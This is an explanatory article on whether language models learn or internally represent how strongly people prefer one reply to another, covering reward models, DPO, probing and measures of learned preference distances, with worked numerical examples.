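# Whether language models internally represent how strongly they prefer one output to another

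## What preference strength is, and how language models learn preferences

Companies train chatbots partly on human choices. A person reads two replies to the same question and picks the better one. Training then makes the language model (the program that writes the replies) more likely to produce the kind of reply people pick. Preference strength is how much better the person thinks the chosen reply is than the other.

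Suppose two replies are identical except that one has an obvious spelling mistake. In a second pair, one reply gives accurate health information and the other gives medical advice that could seriously hurt someone. Nearly everyone picks the correctly spelled reply in the first pair and the accurate one in the second, so a ranking records the two preferences as equal. A graded scale can record that the second preference is much stronger.

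*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example in which counting wins favors the worse model. One model avoids a critical medical error on a single question, an improvement worth 100 units. Another has better spelling and style on two other questions, worth 0.2 units each. The second model wins two questions out of three, though it is much worse overall. A language model trained on records of which reply won may have learned only to predict the winner. If it also learned how much better the winner was, researchers should be able to find a number inside the model that represents the size of the difference.

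### Ordinal and cardinal information

Ordinal information gives only the order of the options, while cardinal information also gives the distances between them. A list of mountains from tallest to shortest is ordinal, and adding their heights makes it cardinal.

Economists represent preferences with utilities, which are numbers fitted to the options so that the differences between them reproduce people's choices. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) defines preference strength as the difference between two utilities. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, so a utility of 7 means nothing alone, but it is meaningful to say that one difference is five times as large as another.

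To choose between two certain outcomes, it's enough to know which one is preferred, but a choice involving risk can also depend on how strong the preferences are. Kaufmann and colleagues describe an AI system that must pick between a risky action, usually good and occasionally catastrophic, and a safe action that is always mediocre. Suppose the catastrophe has utility 0, the good outcome has utility 100, and the risky action goes well nine times in ten, so its average utility is 90. The risky action is then better than the safe one if the mediocre outcome has utility 50, but worse if it has utility 95. The order of the three outcomes is the same in both cases, so the order alone doesn't determine which action is better. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern formalized this in 1947 by proving that anyone whose choices between gambles meet four consistency conditions chooses as if maximizing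 the average of some cardinal utility.

Preference strength also lets us infer preferences between outputs that nobody has compared. If a person strongly prefers output A to C and only slightly prefers A to B, they must prefer B to C.

### Collecting human comparisons

Annotators, who are usually paid, supply the choices. An annotator reads a prompt (the user's question or the conversation so far) and two replies that models wrote to it, then records a judgment. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook (Lambert, 2026), describes the common formats. In the simplest, the annotator picks one reply, sometimes with the option of declaring a tie. In a graded comparison, the annotator marks how much better the winner is, for instance on a five-point scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Some early work used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties.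 In another format, annotators rate each reply by itself, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), and the builders of the dataset then pair a highly rated reply with a lower-rated one. In every format, "better" means only better than the other reply, and both may be wrong.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a carefully collected NVIDIA dataset of over 40,000 comparisons. Three to five annotators independently compared each pair of replies, rating one "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other, which gives a scale from −3 to +3 with no zero. Each annotator also wrote a sentence or two justifying the rating. The team discarded any pair for which an annotator had called both replies invalid. For each remaining pair, it took the three scores that agreed most, dropped the pair if those scores lay more than two points apart, and otherwise averaged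 them and rounded to a whole number.

That last step mixes how strongly each person prefers a reply with what share of people prefer it. If two annotators find reply B slightly better and one finds reply A slightly better, the average is a third of a point, which rounds to zero. Two replies that everybody finds equally good would also get a zero. Annotators can have strong preferences on both sides of a contested pair, which is a pair where they disagree about which reply is better. The filter also removes the pairs with the sharpest disagreement before training.

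Grades are hard to compare because "better" may not lie halfway between "slightly better" and "much better", and it may mean different things to different people. In the NVIDIA data, annotators from one contractor tended to choose "better" whichever reply they preferred, while those from another tended to choose grades near the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two groups were trained differently or that one had easier prompts. Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse reply with the better one, on more than 25,000 pairs, and rescaled each person's answers by that person's typical spread. Dollar amounts are evenly spaced, but the payments were hypothetical, and the method assumes that an extra dollar matters equally to a person at every amount. Kaufmann and colleagues use indirect signs of strength, such as how quickly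 an annotator answers (a quick answer tends to mean a clear preference) or how much annotators agree. They warn that both signs are noisy, because some people answer slowly and some texts are long.

### Training a reward model

A reward model takes a prompt and a reply and gives the reply a single score. Engineers usually make one by taking a language model that already follows instructions and adding a small layer that turns the model's final internal numbers into the score.

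Annotators supplied choices, though, and no scores. To get from one to the other, engineers assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons:

P(A over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are the two replies, r(x, A) is the score of reply A, and P(A over B) is the probability that a person prefers A. The logistic function σ turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1, and e is about 2.718. The margin is A's score minus B's. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a margin of 2 gives 88%, and a margin of −2 gives 12%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the margin or the probability.

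During training, the reward model scores both replies in a pair. The margin is the chosen reply's score minus the rejected reply's score, and the penalty, called the loss, is −log σ(margin). The loss is about 0.13 when the margin is 2 and about 2.13 when it is −2. For each batch of pairs, an optimizer adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the loss. According to Lambert, engineers mostly make a single pass through the data, because further passes lead the model to memorize the pairs.

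That loss is the same whether the annotator wrote "slightly better" or "much better". Lambert reports that the most common practice is to reduce graded labels to chosen and rejected, which discards the grade. For Llama 2, Meta's 2023 language model, however, engineers subtracted an extra amount from the margin inside the loss, such as 3 for "significantly better" and 0 for "negligibly better", so that the chosen reply had to outscore the rejected one by more when people felt more strongly. They dropped the term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. Other teams multiply the loss by the grade, or treat "significantly better" as a 95% chance of winning. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that engineers pick all these numbers by hand, with no account of how people assign grades. They want a reward model's margin to have the right size as well as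 the right sign, which shows which reply is preferred.

The finished reward model scores the language model's replies in place of the annotators, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to the version it started from, because the scores are only reliable for text similar to the reward model's training data.

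### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, gets by without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same goal, high reward with little drift from the starting model, and worked out which language model would achieve it best for a given reward. They then turned the equation around. If a model is the best one for some reward, its probabilities reveal what that reward is. This is the implicit reward:

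r̂(x, y) = β · log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained, whose weights are θ, gives to the reply y after the prompt x. π_ref(y | x) is the probability that a frozen reference model, usually the model before preference training, gives to the same reply. Engineers set β, a positive number, in advance to control how strongly training penalizes moving away from the reference. The logarithm is natural. A reply's implicit reward is positive if training has made the reply more likely and negative if training has made it less likely.

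Engineers start with the same pairs of chosen and rejected replies. They compute each reply's implicit reward from its probability under both models, then put the difference between the two rewards into the same loss that a reward model uses. The optimizer adjusts the language model directly, raising the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, and makes larger adjustments where the model has the pair in the wrong order. The full equation for the reward has one more term, which depends only on the prompt and so cancels when two replies to the same prompt are compared. Under DPO, the difference in implicit reward between two replies to the same prompt is therefore meaningful, but the implicit rewards of replies to different prompts aren't comparable.

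Preference training of either kind is now one of several stages that shape a finished chatbot's behaviour. Lambert also lists instruction tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

### Activations, probes and steering

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the list and adds the result to it. These lists are the model's activations, or hidden states. Single numbers in the list are hard to interpret because one number often responds to several unrelated concepts, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models. Researchers therefore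 look for directions, which are patterns spread over the whole list.

A linear probe is the simplest tool for finding one. It multiplies every number in the list by a weight and adds up the results, and the total is its prediction. To build a probe for human preference, researchers run a model on many pairs of replies that people have already judged, save the activations, and fit the weights so that the total is high when people preferred A and low when they preferred B. They don't change the model itself. Then they test the probe on pairs that weren't used in the fitting. The extra layer of a reward model also computes a weighted sum of activations. But reward-model training usually changes the rest of the network too, so the activations adapt to that layer.

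A probe can predict preference without detecting a representation of preference. If people tend to prefer longer replies, a probe that detects reply length will predict preference quite well. A probe with enough inputs can also fit chance patterns in the data. Barez and colleagues describe one check, which is to train a second probe on random labels and see how much better the original probe does.

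Steering changes the activations instead of reading them. While the model runs, researchers add a direction, multiplied by a chosen number, to its activations at some layer. The direction may be the weights of a probe, or the average activations for one kind of text minus the average for another. If the output shifts as the number grows, the direction has an effect. In the same experiments, researchers also use two related methods, ablation, which deletes whatever the activations contain along a direction, and patching, which copies in activations from a run on a different text.

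### Decodable, influential, used

Suppose a probe finds a direction in a model's activations that tracks which of two replies people prefer. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, distinguish three claims that someone might make about it:

- The preference is decodable: a probe can predict it from the activations.
- The signal is influential: changing those activations changes the model's output.
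- The signal is used: the model relied on it when it made its own decision.

None of these follows from the one before. Activations can contain information left over from earlier steps that no later layer uses. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found some activations that revealed the count but had no effect on the answer, and others that changed the answer but revealed little about the count. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that early research largely assumed that models use what probes find. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends treating a successful probe as a hypothesis that an intervention must confirm.

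Use is the hardest of the three to establish. Strong steering may make a model do something it never does by itself. Deleting a direction and seeing no change doesn't rule out use, since the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Barez and colleagues count some patching experiments as evidence of use, because patching inserts a value that the model itself produced on another text. Mukherjee and Sitaram are stricter, and claim only the first two properties even after running patching, ablation and steering on dozens of models. The stricter standard looks right for preferences, because a direction that tracks good replies may also track long ones, and patching along it would transfer both signals.

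Each claim also has an ordinal version, about which output is preferred, and a cardinal version, about how strongly. A probe that always identifies the preferred output shows that the order is decodable, but the strength it predicts might still be no larger for the medical error than for the typo. To measure strength separately, Kaufmann and colleagues propose correlating the true and predicted sizes of differences, ignoring which output is preferred. A model could rank every pair correctly and still score zero on this measure.

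### Three meanings of preference

In this research, "preference" can mean three things. The first is what people prefer, which researchers know only through annotators' labels. The second is the answer a language model gives when asked to compare or rate outputs. A model used this way is called a judge, and its answer is its verdict. The third is what a model chooses when the options are its own, such as which of two offered tasks it takes on. Such a choice is a pattern in the model's behaviour and does not establish whether the model wants anything.

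Human preferences, a model's judgments and the model's own outputs can differ on the same material. For example, eight in ten readers may prefer the shorter of two summaries while a model acting as judge picks the longer one, and the same model may produce either kind when it writes its own. Mukherjee and Sitaram also distinguish the judge's verdict from what a probe can read from its activations.

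Comparing any of these with human opinion requires a standard. For probabilities, the standard is calibration, which is how closely a stated or implied probability matches the frequency researchers observe. If a calibrated model implies an 80% chance that people prefer A, then across many such pairs about 80% of people prefer A. Calibration concerns how many people agree, so a perfectly calibrated model could still treat the typo and the medical error alike.

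### Where a margin could be read

A margin is the difference between two scores, which can come from several sources. The units depend on the source, so a gap of two points on a judge's ten-point scale has no fixed relation to a gap of 2 between reward-model scores.

| Place | What the margin is | Whose preference it should reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | The difference between the log-probabilities of two replies, or between their implicit rewards | The model's own tendencies, or people's after preference training |
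| Reward model | The difference between two scores | People's |
| Judge's verdict | The difference between two stated ratings, or how far the judge's probability of answering "A" lies from one half | The judge's, often as a substitute for people's |
| Activations | The difference between a probe's totals for two options, with steering as a test of its effect | Depends on the labels behind the probe |
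| Model's own choices | The difference between utilities fitted to many choices | The model's |

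## What training on pairwise choices can teach about strength

Although a single pairwise choice shows only which reply was preferred, a large collection of choices can also show by how much, because people disagree more often about replies that are close in quality. The Bradley–Terry model makes this relationship exact by setting the difference between two replies' scores equal to the log-odds that one is preferred to the other.

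### The ideal margin

Suppose that a share p of people prefer reply A to reply B, and that a reward model trains on a very large number of their choices. Write m for A's margin over B. Each time someone picks A the loss is −log σ(m), and each time someone picks B it is −log σ(−m), so the average loss is

L(m) = −p · log σ(m) − (1 − p) · log σ(−m)

The slope of this curve is σ(m) − p. Training raises m while the slope is negative, lowers it while the slope is positive, and settles where σ(m) = p. Solving for m gives the ideal margin:

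m = log( p / (1 − p) )

The odds that a person prefers A are p / (1 − p), so the ideal margin is the log-odds. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the general result that, of all functions that take a prompt and two replies and return a number, only the log-odds minimize the average loss.

Say 60% of people prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C. The odds are 1.5 and 9, and the ideal margins are their natural logarithms, 0.405 and 2.197. Margins add, so A's margin over C is 2.603, and about 93% of people should prefer A to C. The model gets that figure without any data comparing A with C. The margins also show relative distance, since B's margin over C is more than five times A's margin over B. In principle, then, wins and losses alone can provide cardinal information.

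### The ideal result for DPO

For a given reward r, Rafailov and colleagues show that the language model with the best balance of high reward and little drift is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

In words, take each reply's probability under the reference model, multiply it by a factor that grows with its reward, and divide by whatever number Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Now divide A's probability by B's, which cancels Z(x). Taking logarithms leaves

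log( π*(A | x) / π*(B | x) ) = log( π_ref(A | x) / π_ref(B | x) ) + (1/β) · ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

Under Bradley–Terry, the difference in reward is the log-odds, so the last term becomes (1/β) · log( p / (1 − p) ). In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) derive this result for perfect training, whether by DPO or by reinforcement learning on a reward model. The trained model's log-ratio for two replies, the log of one's probability over the other's, should equal the reference model's log-ratio plus the log-odds divided by β.

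With β = 0.1, the example works out like this:

| Pair | Share who prefer the first | Ideal margin | Shift in log-ratio | Factor on the probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | 0.405 | 4.05 | about 58 |
| B and C | 90% | 2.197 | 21.97 | about 3.5 billion |

The probabilities of two sensible long replies can easily differ by a factor in the billions, because each is the product of hundreds of token probabilities.

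The shift in the log-ratios depends on β, but the difference in implicit reward does not. At β = 0.5 the log-ratios need to shift by only 0.81 and 4.39, and multiplying by β again gives 0.405 and 2.197. Anyone who infers strength from raw log-ratios therefore has to know β before comparing two models.

They also have to know where the model started. If the reference model's log-ratio favors B by 5, perfect training on the 60% preference for A moves it 4.05 toward A, and B is still the likelier reply. The preference shows up in the change from the reference model. Wills and colleagues add that both replies can lose probability while their ratio moves toward the preferred one. Chen and colleagues found that real models fall well short of what perfect training would achieve.

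### Preferences that no scores can fit

The 93% for A over C was a prediction, and people's actual choices may differ. Suppose only 75% prefer A to C. The ranking is still consistent, with A first and C last, but no three scores reproduce all three percentages. For scores to fit, the log-odds of preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A must sum to zero, and the same must hold for any three replies. Wills and colleagues prove that preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly when they meet this condition, so a larger network doesn't help when they don't.

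In that case, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, training finds the scores whose implied probabilities are closest to the real ones, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. Closeness here is Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If all three pairs appear equally often, the resulting scores imply probabilities of 52% for A over B, 82% for B over C and 83% for A over C. A's margin over B falls from 0.405 to about 0.08, even though people still choose A over B as often as before.

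Pukdee and colleagues also identify a case where the formula is sure to fit, in which the chosen and rejected replies to each prompt come from two independent sources. An engineer can arrange this by taking every chosen reply from a good model and every rejected one from a bad model. A reply's ideal score is then the log of the ratio of its probability under the good model to its probability under the bad one. The fit is perfect, but the margin describes the two models that wrote the replies and doesn't draw on how strongly any person preferred one reply to the other.

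### One label per pair

The derivation assumed many choices for each pair. Most datasets have one. The observed share is then 100%, and its log-odds are infinite.

Chen and colleagues distinguish two situations that look identical in such data: either everyone prefers A, and an infinite ratio is the correct ideal, or one person happened to prefer A, and the dataset needs more votes. The loss is the same in both cases. Its slope at margin m is σ(m) − 1, which is negative for every finite margin, so training keeps pushing the margin up, but less strongly as the margin grows. The size of the slope is 0.5 at a margin of 0, about 0.12 at 2 and under 0.01 at 5. The final margin depends on how long training runs, how large its steps are and what else constrains the weights.

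According to *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024), the difference in implicit reward under DPO grows without limit in this case whatever the value of β, even though β controls the penalty for leaving the reference model. Stopping training early helps unevenly. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) analyzes a simplified language model that ignores word order, where training can lower the probability of even the preferred reply. Choosing when to stop means balancing that failure on pairs of similar replies against learning too little from pairs of dissimilar ones. Two equally strong preferences could therefore end up with quite different margins because one pair of replies was easier to separate.

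Another remedy is to set a finite target. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO whose loss is the squared distance between the implicit-reward margin and one half. This stops the runaway growth, but the target is the same for every labelled pair, whether the rejected reply contains a typo or dangerous medical advice.

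Reward models can partly learn strength of preference from pairwise choices because they generalize. A reward model computes scores from features of the text, so what it learns from one pair affects its scores for similar pairs. If a thousand different pairs each set a formal reply against a casual one, and the formal reply wins 600 times, a network that can't memorize the pairs individually does best by giving all of them a margin near 0.405, the correct margin for a 60% win rate. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) prove that the learned margins approach the true ones if the true reward is smooth enough and comparisons are plentiful.

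The difficulty in learning strength from pairwise choices is getting enough comparisons. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modeling with a chatbot leaderboard that had over 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, or about 26,000 per model. In a typical reward-modeling dataset, each reply appears in one comparison. The margin between two replies' scores is also hardest to learn when people nearly all agree, because the log-odds curve is steep there. Going from 50% to 51% agreement changes the ideal margin by 0.04, while going from 98% to 99% changes it by 0.70.

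For this reason, Sun and colleagues suggest comparing replies that are close in reward. Elsewhere in the same paper, they recommend comparing replies that are far apart, because annotators make fewer mistakes on them. In one of their worked cases, the share of correct labels rises from 67% to 84% when the variance in quality grows tenfold. So the comparisons that most reliably teach a model which reply is better are poor for teaching it how much better.

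### Many scales for one ranking

Engineers usually check a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs in which it scores the preferred reply higher. Accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin between the two scores. Wills and colleagues prove that a model reaches the best possible accuracy whenever its margins have the right signs, whatever their sizes. So although low loss guarantees good accuracy, a model with good accuracy can still have margins of the wrong size.

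Sun and colleagues call the weaker property order consistency, which means that the learned reward ranks any two replies in the same order as the true reward. This holds whenever the learned reward is a strictly increasing function of the true one. If the true rewards for three replies are 0, 1 and 5, then learned rewards of 0, 1 and 2 are order-consistent, and so are 0, 1 and 1,000.

The spacing between scores also depends on which formula engineers choose. Sun and colleagues show the assumptions needed for Bradley–Terry: every reply has a fixed true score, each annotator adds a personal bias to each score and picks the higher total, and the differences between biases follow the logistic curve. Replacing that curve with the normal distribution gives the 1927 Thurstone model. IPO's squared loss gives a third spacing, because its target is +1/2 when A wins and −1/2 when B wins, which makes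 the ideal margin A's share of wins minus one half.

| Formula | Margin at 60% | Margin at 90% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.405 | 2.197 | 5.4 |
| Thurstone | 0.253 | 1.282 | 5.1 |
| IPO | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 |

The same choices give three different estimates of how many times stronger the second preference is, and choice data can hardly settle which is right. Thurstone's model predicts that A is chosen over C 94% of the time and Bradley–Terry predicts 93%, so telling them apart would take thousands of votes on that one pair.

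### The reward gap and the noise

In the Bradley–Terry model, annotators are equally erratic on every prompt. Real prompts vary. A request for a poem leaves more room for taste than a sum does, and an unclear question leads people to judge different things. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, write this as

P(A over B) = σ( ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ) / q(x) )

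Here q(x) is the amount of noise on prompt x. Doubling both the reward gap and the noise leaves the probability unchanged, so binary choices can determine only the gap divided by the noise. Suppose 73% of people prefer one poem to another and 73% prefer one explanation of a sum to another. The ideal margin is 1 in both cases, but the poems could differ four times as much in reward as the explanations if judgments of poems are four times as noisy. Collecting more votes would make the 73% estimates more precise but would not show whether the reward gaps differ.

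Strength labels sometimes solve the problem. Khorasani and colleagues study a score equal to the reward gap minus a known margin, divided by the noise. Suppose the known margins are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C. Adding the first two scores and subtracting the third cancels both the reward gaps and the margins, so the noise stays unknown. If all three margins are 1, the reward gaps still cancel, but a margin of 1 remains, divided by the noise, so the noise can be calculated. In general, the scores determine the noise only if the known margins can't be reproduced by giving each reply a number and taking the differences. A single margin can always be reproduced this way, so one comparison can't determine the noise, and most prompts in the data that Khorasani and colleagues used have only one distinct pair of replies.

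### Agreement and intensity

Even if a thousand annotators labeled every pair, with the same amount of noise for each pair, the ideal margin would still measure how many people prefer A, not how much they prefer it.

Suppose 99% of people prefer a reply with a typo removed. For another prompt, 70% prefer a reply that tells the user to see a doctor, while 30% find it alarmist. The ideal margins are 4.60 and 0.85. Suppose also that removing the typo is worth 0.1 units to anyone, and that the medical advice is worth 100 units to those who prefer it and -5 units to the others. The advice does hundreds of times more good on average, but its margin is less than a fifth as large.

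Agreement can sometimes indicate how strong a preference is. In Sun and colleagues' account, people see the same true gap through their own biases, and a bigger gap overcomes more of those biases. Where disagreement comes from that kind of error, a larger share of people agreeing means a larger gap. The account fails when people want different things, as with the medical advice, or when a difference is trivial but impossible to miss, as with the typo.

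Whitfill and Slocum looked for this failure in their data on what annotators would pay for the better reply. They report that the payments cluster more tightly than a logistic curve allows, with thinner tails, and count this against Bradley–Terry. That evidence is weak, because the logistic assumption concerns how judgments of one pair vary, whereas the payment data combine thousands of pairs with different true gaps. In a more relevant check, they trained one model on the payments and another on plain choices, then compared each model's implicit-reward margins with payments on new pairs. The squared error was 56% smaller for the model trained on payments. Some of that reduction may come from a difference in units, since squared error also penalizes margins whose relative sizes are right but whose scale is wrong.

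### The case for cardinal feedback

Whitfill and Slocum argue that alignment needs a different kind of data. Their main theorem is that no training method that uses only data on which reply is better can always select the best available model.

The proof uses two models, with model 1 better on one prompt and model 2 better on another. Two developers agree about both comparisons, but one cares more about the first prompt and so prefers model 1 overall, while the other prefers model 2. Both would supply the same labels, so a training method must return the same model to each of them, and one won't get the model they prefer.

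The theorem treats every label as a fixed fact about what the developer prefers, so it leaves out the information in disagreement. A defender of Bradley–Terry would say that choice frequencies supply this information. The practical case therefore rests more on the earlier arguments about single labels and agreement than on the theorem. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) does take frequencies into account for a population of people who differ, and finds that even the best method using comparisons can fall short of the highest achievable average utility. The paper leaves open whether a little extra information would eliminate that shortfall.

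With payments, Whitfill and Slocum prove a positive result. Fit the reward differences to the payments by squared error, and training selects the best model, given enough data and the assumption that a dollar is worth the same at every amount. They call the DPO version of this method CDPO, for cardinal DPO, and tested it against ordinary DPO in three ways:

- In a small setting, annotators judged replies from two models that differed on only three prompts, then said which model they preferred overall. CDPO favored the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases and DPO in 83%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%. (They can add up to more than 100% because either choice counts as correct when an annotator is indifferent.)
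- In a simulation, a reward model stood in for people. CDPO learned from its exact margins and DPO from the signs alone. CDPO reached 50% higher average reward, and did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. Its advantage came mostly from pairs with large margins.
- With real payments and a full training run, the two methods produced the preferred reply about equally often, 51.6% of the time for CDPO and 51.1% for DPO. Weighting each pair by its payment widened the gap to 56.7% against 52.8%. DPO did better on pairs that differed only in style, by 66.7% to 55.6%.

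The simulation gives the most favorable result of these because it assumes annotators report strength without noise, which no real annotator does. The result on real data is more modest but follows the expected pattern, in that CDPO doesn't get more pairs right, but the pairs it does get right matter more.

Sun and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a reward model's purpose is to find good replies, so any order-consistent reward will do, meaning any reward that ranks replies in the right order. If a system writes sixteen replies to a question and returns the one with the highest score, stretching or squeezing the scores without reordering them doesn't change which reply it returns. They propose replacing Bradley–Terry with a plain classifier that takes one reply at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison.

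The size of reward differences matters when reinforcement learning adjusts a language model under a penalty for drift. The reward enters the ideal result through exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. At β = 0.1, a margin of 0.4 between two outputs multiplies their probability ratio by 55, and a margin of 0.8 multiplies it by nearly 3,000. Changing the scores can therefore produce a different model even if their order stays the same. Training also makes trade-offs between prompts. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out examples through a DPO run and found that 27% had a higher loss at the end than at the start, even as the average fell. Ordinal labels don't record how much people care about each prompt, so that can't determine which prompts lose out.

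### Testing whether a model has learned distances

Since accuracy can't detect graded learning, Kaufmann and colleagues correlate the sizes of differences instead. Their measure is the Pearson Distance Correlation:

PDC = Corr( |u(X) − u(X′)|, |û(X) − û(X′)| )

X and X′ are two replies drawn at random, u is the true utility, and û is the model's score. The vertical bars denote absolute value. Corr is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the predicted distances are an increasing linear function of the true ones and 0 when the two have no linear relation.

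Take three replies with true utilities 0, 1 and 5, and a model that scores them 0, 1 and 2. It ranks them perfectly.

| Pair (true utilities) | True distance | Predicted distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 0 and 5 | 5 | 2 |

The correlation between the last two columns is about 0.69. This model has learned only the ranks, since anyone who knew just the order would assign scores of 0, 1 and 2. Its correlation is still fairly high because the outermost pair has the largest distance in both columns, as it must in any correct ranking. A model that had learned the spacing, with scores of 0, 1 and 4, would have a correlation above 0.99. A model with scores of 0, 4 and 5 would also rank perfectly, but its correlation would be slightly below zero.

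Kaufmann and colleagues describe a PDC of 0 as the baseline for a model that ranks replies well but has learned no distances. They checked this on synthetic data by shuffling the predicted distances among pairs. But a reward model gives each reply a single score, so for any three replies, the largest distance must equal the sum of the other two. Shuffled distances generally don't meet this constraint. A fairer baseline is the PDC computed after replacing the model's scores with their ranks, and only improvement over that figure is evidence that the model has learned distances. One of their own results is consistent with this. When they scrambled the response times used in training as a sign of strength, so that the times carried no information, the PDC stayed above zero. They attribute this to the method's robustness to noise, but the choices alone would have produced some correlation.

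If a program draws the two replies independently, it will sometimes pair a reply with itself, and in the three-reply example those zero distances raise the measure from 0.69 to 0.88. Because the measure ignores direction, a model can score a perfect 1 with every preference reversed, as long as it gets the distances right. Kaufmann and colleagues intend the measure to be used alongside accuracy. Its advantage over calibration error is that it stays the same when every reply's score is multiplied by ten, which would greatly change the probabilities those scores imply.

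The larger difficulty is that nobody knows the true utilities of real replies. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest training a Bradley–Terry model on a whole dataset and treating its scores as the truth when they evaluate models trained on smaller parts. That tests whether a model extracts distances efficiently, but the distances are still log-odds, so they reflect agreement rather than intensity. Hypothetical payments would be a more direct standard for intensity. The most informative test pairs are those where payments and vote shares conflict, such as a typo that everyone notices and medical advice that people dispute. Comparing a model's margins with both standards on these pairs would show whether it has learned how many people agree or something closer to how much they care.

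## Strength in the probabilities a model gives its outputs

A language model gives every possible reply a probability, so it has a margin between any two replies even if nobody has trained it on preferences. Researchers compute that margin in three main ways, which can give different results for which reply the model favors. The terms "log-probability margin" and "logit" can refer to more than one of these methods.

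### Three margins from the same model

A model writes one token at a time, and a reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the raw margin is the difference between two such sums:

raw margin = log π(A | x) − log π(B | x)

Each token's probability is below 1, so its logarithm is negative and every extra token lowers the total. Long replies therefore tend to have low totals however good they are. The length-normalized margin divides each total by the reply's number of tokens, written |A| and |B|:

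length-normalized margin = log π(A | x) / |A| − log π(B | x) / |B|

DPO trains the implicit-reward margin, which is β times the difference between the two replies' changes in log-probability relative to the reference model.

Suppose A is a careful answer of 40 tokens with a total log-probability of −40, and B is a curt answer of 10 tokens with a total of −15. With β = 0.1, the margins are:

| Margin | Score of A | Score of B | A minus B | Favors |
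|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | −40 | −15 | −25 | B |
| Length-normalized | −1.0 | −1.5 | +0.5 | A |
| Implicit reward, if the reference totals are −46 and −18 | +0.6 | +0.3 | +0.3 | A |
| Implicit reward, if the reference totals are −38 and −16 | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.3 | B |

The trained model is the same in every row, but dividing by length reverses the sign of the margin, and so does changing the reference model. The sizes aren't comparable either, because the raw margin is a total, the normalized margin is an average per token, and the implicit margin depends on β.

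The raw margin shows how much more often the model would produce one output than the other when sampled. At −25, it would produce B about 72 billion times as often as A. Chen and colleagues point out that nobody has a clear way to sample from length-normalized probabilities, so a normalized margin may not correspond to any behavior. Researchers still use normalized margins to rank replies of different lengths, as *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) does with sets of five replies.

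The implicit reward needs the reference model, which isn't always available. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes a workaround that sets the reference probability of every reply to 1. This leaves only β times the raw log-probability, so a score labelled "implicit reward" may be a raw score with the usual bias toward short replies. Some algorithms use both the raw margin and the margin relative to the reference model. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) trains on the relative margin, which it calls a logit, and adds a penalty only while the raw margin still favors the rejected reply.

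### How often the sign is right

In 2024, Chen and colleagues checked whether these margins at least have the right sign. They measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred reply the higher probability, with and without length normalization. They report results for 14 open models, from GPT-2 to 7-billion-parameter models such as Llama 2 and Mistral, on 1,000 examples from each of six datasets.

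Most preference-trained models scored below 60%, where guessing would give 50%. One of them, Zephyr-7B-DPO, scored 46.5% on raw margins and 50.9% on normalized ones for the test portion of HH-RLHF, a dataset of human choices released by Anthropic. On pairs of Reddit comments ranked by votes, it scored 23.4% and 42.5% respectively. A score of 23% means that something pushes the margin the wrong way, likely length, because preferred replies are usually longer. GPT-2, a far weaker model with no preference training, scored 23.9% on the same Reddit pairs.

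The one large exception was Zephyr-7B-DPO's score of 95% after normalization on a synthetic dataset, but the model it started from already scored 94%, so the high score can't be attributed to preference training. Scores on two datasets with several replies per prompt aren't comparable with the rest, because a model had to put all the replies in exactly the right order. On one of these two datasets, Zephyr-7B-DPO scored 1.8% with raw margins and 3.5% with normalized ones.

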